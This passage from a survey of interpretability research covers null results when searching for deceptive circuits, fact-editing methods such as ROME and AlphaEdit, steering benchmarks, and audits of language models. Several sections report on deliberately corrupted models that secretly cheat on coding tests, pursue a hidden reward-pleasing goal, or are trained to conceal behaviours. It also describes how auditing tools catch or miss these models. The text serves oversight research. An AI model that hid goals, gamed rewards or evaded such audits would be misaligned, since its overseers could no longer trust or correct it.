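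But there may be no fixed set of features. Two runs could divide the same information differently, as two maps can divide a country into counties or into river basins. Ameisen and colleagues found something similar in their transcoders. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries divided the contexts more finely. To study the general concept, the researchers had to group features by hand.

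Features can still be useful despite this instability. If suppressing a feature reliably changes the output, that result holds whether or not another run would have found the same feature. But the instability makes a search that finds nothing much less convincing, because a dictionary without a feature for deception might have contained one if training had started from different random numbers.

### Why finding nothing proves little

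Imagine that researchers can explain 30% of a model's computation and find no deceptive circuit there. Before they looked, they thought there was a 10% chance that the model had one. If it was equally likely to be anywhere, and they would certainly have recognised it, the chance that it exists is now

(0.1 × 0.7)/(0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) ≈ 7%.

They have learned very little from the search, because it gives no direct evidence about the other 70% of the computation. If they had explained 95% of it, the same calculation would give about 0.6%.

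The assumption that the circuit is equally likely to be anywhere is also too optimistic. Transcoders and SAEs learn to rebuild the activations that common text produces, so they tend to explain common behaviour best. A circuit that activates only on a rare trigger is more likely to be in the unexplained part. If there was a 5% chance that it was in the explained part, finding nothing there would lower the probability that the circuit exists from 10% to about 9.5%.

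One reason for optimism is that a circuit has many parts, and researchers might recognise it from a few. Suppose it has ten parts, each with an independent 30% chance of being in the explained portion. Researchers would see at least one part 97% of the time. But a single part, such as a feature for secrecy, could also belong to a circuit for writing spy novels. If researchers needed at least five parts to recognise the circuit, they would succeed only 15% of the time.

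Low coverage could also be enough if researchers knew that every dangerous plan had to pass through one small part of the model, because they could watch only that part. The J-space is the most promising candidate so far, because reasoning through unspoken steps seems to depend on it. But Gurnee and colleagues say they don't claim that all harmful reasoning passes through it. They warn that a model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without the J-space, just as it continues a Spanish passage after the swap.

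Their experiments on deliberately corrupted models show how much a negative result depends on where and how an auditor looks. One model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When it began to answer ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick" appeared in its J-space, even when there was no test to cheat on. The lens showed no such signal on requests that didn't involve code, so an auditor who tried only those would have missed it.

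Another model had a hidden goal of pleasing the systems that score models' answers during training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. The ordinary logit lens, applied at the same places, showed neither word. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew what goal the model's trainers had hidden, so they knew which words to look for.

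## Whether knowing a mechanism improves forecasts and corrections

An incomplete explanation of a model can still be useful if it helps someone correct the model or predict its mistakes. But people can also do both without knowing the mechanism, by testing the model on more inputs, rewording its prompt or training it further. Finding the mechanism is worth the effort only where knowing it works better than these methods.

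### Finding a fact and rewriting it

Facts are a convenient test case for corrections, because it's easy to see whether a correction has worked. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where the language model GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. They ran each prompt three times:

1. In an ordinary run, they saved all the activations.
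2. In a second run, they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable.
3. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one saved activation, to see how much of the lost probability came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt.

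They tested this account by rewriting facts. They treated the last set of weights in one MLP, *W*, as a memory. A pattern of activations *k* stands for the subject, and *Wk* is what the layer adds to the stream in response. Their method, ROME, first finds an addition *v*\* that would make the model answer "Paris". It then changes *W* so that the layer produces *v*\* whenever it receives the Space Needle's pattern, *k*\*:

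*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*)(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

*C* summarises the patterns that occur in ordinary text, and steers the change away from directions that many other subjects use.

Suppose a pattern has two numbers and the layer adds a single number, which favours Seattle if positive and Paris if negative. The weights are (3, 1) and the Space Needle's pattern is (1, 0), so the layer adds 3. To make it add −3, the formula (without *C*) changes the weights to (−3, 1).

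In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This seemed to support the idea of finding a mechanism and making the correction there.

### Why the located layer hardly mattered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* whether editing a fact works best at the layer where tracing locates it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs around a given layer. They then edited that layer with ROME and measured how far the new answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

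At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These percentages need careful reading because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. Most of the variation was therefore probably between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. The high scores also show that an edit works at almost any layer. They found the same lack of connection with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they designed an editing task to resemble the tracing procedure as closely as possible, tracing predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still predicted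 it far better.

Both sets of results can be right, because tracing shows where restoring information is enough to bring back the old answer, while editing shows where new information is enough to override it. Every layer adds to the same stream, so an edit can outweigh a fact without changing the layer that supplies it. If layer 15 adds 5 to the score for Seattle and an edit at layer 6 adds 10 to the score for Paris, Paris will score higher. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well, in which case the exact layer wouldn't matter.

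The general account of how the model recalls facts helped Meng and colleagues choose which kind of component to edit and at which token. The finding that a particular fact sits in a particular layer added almost nothing. Hase and colleagues point out that, to confirm they had found the right component, many researchers had edited it and seen the behaviour change. This is weak evidence if editing other components would have changed the behaviour too.

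Overriding a fact also differs from replacing it. In 2023 Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested edited models on questions that required a further step of reasoning from the edited fact. If an edit gives a country a new prime minister, for example, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister's spouse is. The models usually repeated the edited fact but did badly on the further questions, a failure that a test asking only for the edited fact would miss.

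### Protecting everything else

An edit can also damage facts it was supposed to leave alone. In the small example, suppose Pike Place Market, another Seattle landmark, has the pattern (0.6, 0.8). Before the edit, the layer adds 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 for the market. With the new weights it adds −1, so the edit has changed the market's location to Paris as well. Such damage can build up over many edits. Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported in 2024 that repeatedly editing a model leads to gradual and then catastrophic forgetting.

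*AlphaEdit* (2024) proposes to fix this by allowing only changes that have no effect on a chosen set of protected patterns. The changes that don't affect the layer's output for the market are multiples of (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the market's pattern, (0.6, 0.8). Adding −7.5 times this direction gives the weights (−3, 5.5). The layer still adds −3 for the Space Needle, but it adds 2.6 for the market, as it did before the edit.

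The guarantee covers only the patterns the editor protects. For a third landmark with the pattern (0, 1), the edit changes the layer's addition from 1 to 5.5. Protecting that landmark too would leave no direction free for the edit in this example. Real patterns contain thousands of numbers, so many more directions are available, though each protected pattern can remove one.

*CrispEdit* (2026) protects a model's general abilities instead of a list of patterns. It estimates how much moving the weights in each direction would raise the model's error on other tasks, and limits the edit to directions that hardly raise it. For example, if moving two weights by *a* and *b* adds 50*a*² + 0.01*b*² to the error, a step of 0.1 in the first weight adds 0.5, while the same step in the second adds 0.0001. An approximation makes the calculation practical for models with billions of weights. The paper leaves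 uses such as removing harmful answers to future work.

Both methods make corrections safer by measuring what else a change would disturb. They don't add to our understanding of how the model recalls a fact, and an editor can take these measurements without knowing how that recall or the model's other abilities work.

### Prompting against steering

People often want to correct a model's manner or habits, and the obvious alternative to an internal method is to ask the model to change. In January 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making two Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. An answer scored well only if it showed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. Prompting worked best, followed by further training, and steering with features from sparse autoencoders did much worse. The benchmark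 also tested how well each method detected concepts, and the autoencoders did worse than the simple difference in average activations.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how much performance models lose when they are steered. They tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that takes a description such as "be funny", picks autoencoder features that distinguish funny answers from others, and sets their strengths. They tried to give two Llama models 14 different styles as the models answered 171 multiple-choice exam questions. Another model graded the style and coherence of each answer.

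| Model and method | Style (out of 5) | Coherence (out of 5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no change | 2.78 | 4.6 | 64.1% |
| 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.6 | 66.2% |
| 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.2 | 46.3% |
| 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.5 | 52.9% |
| 70B, no change | 3.09 | 4.9 | 85.5% |
| 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.9 | 86.9% |
| 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.9 | 73.4% |
| 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.4 | 79.0% |

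Steering can make a model much less accurate. When Auto Steer was used to try to make the smaller model "educational", the model answered 24.7% of the questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing among four options. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers that were marked wrong because they didn't state a choice in the required form.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance, but in their experiment it did no harm partly because it had so little effect, raising the larger model's style score by only 0.02. Auto Steer changed the style more, which seems to contradict AxBench's results. The scoring probably explains much of the difference, since answers that showed the concept but made no sense earned little credit on AxBench.

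Neither experiment tests much understanding, so they don't show that understanding is useless for corrections. Auto Steer chooses features by their association with a style, without modelling what later layers do with them. Models built around a known mechanism have produced better results. Lee and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on knee X-rays, in which a model first predicted medical concepts that specialists had chosen and then based its diagnosis on them. When specialists corrected the predicted concepts, the diagnoses improved significantly. But experts must choose such a model's concepts in advance, and those concepts rarely suit another task.

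### Forecasting which rule a model has learned

Knowing a mechanism could also help forecast what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues tested this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), using 270 small transformers that judged strings of parentheses. In the training data, every correct string was properly nested, like "(())", and every incorrect one had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could therefore learn either to check the nesting or to compare the counts. The two rules give different answers for strings such as ")(", which the training data didn't contain.

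All 270 models judged familiar kinds of string with at least 99% accuracy. On new kinds, some counted symbols, some mostly checked the nesting, and another 18 went by the first symbol alone. Those 18 can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the incorrect ones. Nobody could have discovered from their scores on familiar strings that they would use it on new ones.

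Li and colleagues then looked for a sign of the nesting rule in how the models processed familiar strings. In a properly nested string, read from left to right, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones, as they do at the third symbol of "())". Some attention heads consistently gave such points more attention than the rest, or consistently less. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on new strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head.

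They also compared this sign with a forecast made without examining the models' internals, using only the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay in training. The table gives the AUROC on models not used to fit the forecasts.

| Forecast based on | Training settings like those of known models | A new combination of settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
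| The attention heads described above | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

Looking inside was therefore the worse method when similar models had already shown what to expect, and the better one when they hadn't. A developer with a new kind of model is closer to the second situation.

The result was weaker for 79 small language models that turned statements into questions. From "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model should produce "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that has learned to move the first auxiliary verb instead produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" Li and colleagues looked for an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary verb. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly used the right rule on new sentences. The paper's figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did, so finding the head improved the forecast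 only a little.

### A sign that works against what it predicts

Li and colleagues got a stranger result when they forced every attention head in the parenthesis models to spread its attention evenly, which removed the pattern they had used as a sign. If the models used that pattern to check nesting, they should have become worse at checking it.

For one type of head it did. But the more common type attended to the violations when the string ended on a violation, and to the other symbols when it didn't. Models with heads that behaved this way on the new strings followed the nesting rule more closely after the change. So having these heads predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the heads made it follow the rule less closely. In the question-forming models, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference.

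Such a sign is useful for forecasting a model's behavior but not for correcting it. A developer who strengthened the heads associated with checking nesting, to get more models to check it, would have made many of them worse.

An intervention's effect on familiar inputs was also a poor predictor of its effect on unfamiliar ones. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate for the damage on familiar strings but fail on new ones. A researcher who disables a component and sees no change on one set of inputs has therefore learned little about what the component does on others.

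Causal knowledge can still improve forecasts. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Jing Huang and colleagues in which features that caused a model's answers predicted its errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features that didn't. Researchers at OpenAI also used a bracket-counting circuit they had found to predict, correctly, that a long list would cause a mistake.

All these forecasts relied on outside knowledge, however, because Li and colleagues knew both rules before they looked for signs of either. Anyone who knows the rival rules can also test the network by typing ")(". Looking inside would be most valuable when nobody has thought of the second rule, and this experiment didn't test that.

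### Turning an explanation into a proof

In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues found a way to use an explanation of how a network works to get a guarantee about every input, which ordinary testing can't provide. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers and tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each transformer.

With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The simplest proof runs the network on all of them and counts the mistakes. It requires no understanding of how the network works, but each additional number makes the proof 64 times as long.

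An explanation allows a shorter proof. These networks have one layer, which pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this by checking that larger numbers attract enough extra attention and that the network copies each number correctly, then working out how much the smaller numbers could interfere in the worst case. Checking every combination of three numbers takes about 262,000 steps, while checking every pair takes about 4,000. Each saving depends on knowing that some detail of the input can't matter much.

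The shorter proofs guarantee less, because they have to assume that everything they leave out goes wrong at once. Gross and colleagues measured this trade-off with 102 ways of constructing a proof on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave higher guaranteed accuracies. That makes sense, because an explanation lets a proof deal with many inputs together, but the proof has to allow for any difference between the explanation and the network.

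This gives a way to score explanations without relying on anyone's sense of having understood. It also deals with the risk that many small omitted effects add up on an unusual input, because a proof must bound their total.

That requirement is also the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. Trained weights contain many small irregularities with no apparent pattern. These mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof that can't describe them has to assume that they add up, which can leave it guaranteeing nothing. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the same approach to a harder task, combining shuffles, and their proofs guaranteed nothing for about half the networks. Chun Hei Yip and others who had worked with Gross also used it on the MLP in modular addition networks. These networks have only one layer or one hidden layer. In a language model, errors in the account of each layer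 would carry into dozens of later layers.

The proofs also need an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for giving a patient a harmless reply. The short proofs have no practical use yet, because running every input through the networks that Gross and colleagues studied is quick. They would be more useful for networks with too many inputs to list, since a proof covers every input and testing a sample could miss a rare trigger.

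### Internal tools in the hands of an investigator

The most direct comparison for large language models gives one investigator a tool for looking inside the model and another only the model's visible behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function with two parameters, "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 attempts, its explanation gave the function's output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had apparently caused it.

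An automated process found thousands of such behaviours and tested what happened when it edited the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues turned the results into 1,294 claims about Gemma, each stating that a particular edit would change how often a particular behaviour occurred. They gave AI agents the original conversation and asked how likely each claim was to be true. Some agents could also use one of three tools: an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about activations; a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in words; or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the AUROC of the agents' answers.

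| Evidence | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any of the agents, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. More tool calls didn't help either.

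The agents did pay attention to the tools, which sometimes misled them. In one case, Gemma had to look up a channel on the streaming site Twitch, but the user hadn't named one. Gemma chose "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated function. The natural-language autoencoder kept describing famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the agent using it wrongly decided that the default setting didn't matter. An agent without the tool recognized that the setting did matter.

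Karvonen and colleagues also found a more general reason, which is that the tools usually described both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Of 479 edits that changed a behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the cause for only 3. The agents needed to know how likely a behaviour would be after a given edit to the prompt, P(Y | do(X)), but the tools gave them more observations.

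The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the value of a causal account, because the agents never had one. Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering and patching because an agent that could intervene would have been running the experiment rather than predicting its result. They also admit that nobody needs a tool for these questions, since it is easy to edit the prompt and see what happens. They chose them as a stand-in for questions that nobody can check that way, such as whether a model behaved well because it privately suspected a test. If a tool doesn't help with the questions that can be checked, there is less reason to trust it on the others.

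Forecasts did improve when Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the results of thousands of edits to its own prompts. It became about as good as Opus 4.8 at predicting such results. A different model trained on the same records did just as well, so the improvement came from evidence about Qwen's behaviour, not from special access to its own workings.

### Why audits of altered models give other results

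In several earlier experiments, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal or habit. Investigators who had the same kinds of tools for examining the model's internals found the goal or habit more often than those without them.

Karvonen and colleagues think that this kind of training makes the task easier because it leaves unusual traces. One model had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. A successful strategy was to look at which concepts were active as the model began its reply and pick one that appeared nowhere in the conversation. This strategy wouldn't have worked for the mistaken program, which was caused by an ordinary word in the prompt.

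Even for altered models, the benefit depends on how the researchers trained them. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent tried to identify hidden behaviours in models trained not to disclose them. For one group of models, tools that examined activations raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For another group, the agent performed worse with 9 of the 12 tools tested than without them. The best tools overall helped the agent question the model without examining its internals.

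Questioning a model works well if its answers or written reasoning reveal what drives its decisions. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often models openly relied on a planted bias in their written reasoning and how well an auditor could identify the bias without internal tools. *Pando* (2026) trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give false explanations and some to give none. Asking the model worked at least as well as any internal method when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, some internal methods did better, particularly those that measured how sensitive the output was to each part of the input. Most of the others still failed because their results mixed the features that determined the decision with many that didn't.

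So internal tools seem most likely to help when a model doesn't reveal its reasons and the tool identifies what the decision depends on. Safety researchers worry most about models that don't reveal their reasons, but it is unclear whether today's tools can identify what a decision depends on when the behaviour arose in ordinary training.

### Judging explanations by their predictions

Lee and colleagues propose that an explanation should be falsifiable, be reproducible by other researchers, including on unfamiliar data, and predict something new. They rated four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and judged that none yet clearly meets all three standards.

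Their main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender for the doctor and the English sentence doesn't give one. The model chooses the masculine "El doctor", and a researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice. Suppose that in the training data every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. The neuron might then detect doctors, which would mean that the model infers gender from profession, or it might detect men, which would be harmless. Both explanations fit all the training data. They disagree about new sentences:

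| Sentence | If the neuron detects doctors | If the neuron detects men |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor lost her stethoscope | Active | Inactive |
| The nurse lost his stethoscope | Inactive | Active |

The right correction depends on what the neuron detects. Switching it off would remove a bias if it detects doctors, but could make the model give male nurses the wrong gender if it detects men.

Lee and colleagues then imagine that nobody has noticed this kind of bias. A researcher might see that the model represents profession and gender along overlapping directions, and predict that it will make mistakes on sentences that don't follow the usual association between them. The researcher could then test such sentences before any user came across the problem. The explanation would have revealed something that outside testing alone might have missed, because testers can only try what they think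 of.

This second part is a proposal that Lee and colleagues haven't yet tested on a real model. They note that researchers would first have to choose a precise measure of overlap, since the predicted failures depend on the measure. Outside testers can also guess causes without looking inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a model's behaviour. They described each behaviour to older versions of Claude, which had no access to the tool's findings, and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the tool's suggestion was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. A fair test of an explanation would therefore count only the predictions that a well-informed outsider wouldn't have made without it.

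The standard must also specify what kind of prediction counts. Forecasts based on the attention heads in the parenthesis models would pass a test on new strings, but for many of the heads they would fail a test of what happens when someone removes the head. An auditor who only decides which models to release could reasonably rely on such heads. A developer repairing a model needs an explanation that has correctly predicted the results of interventions, tested on the kinds of input where the repair must work.
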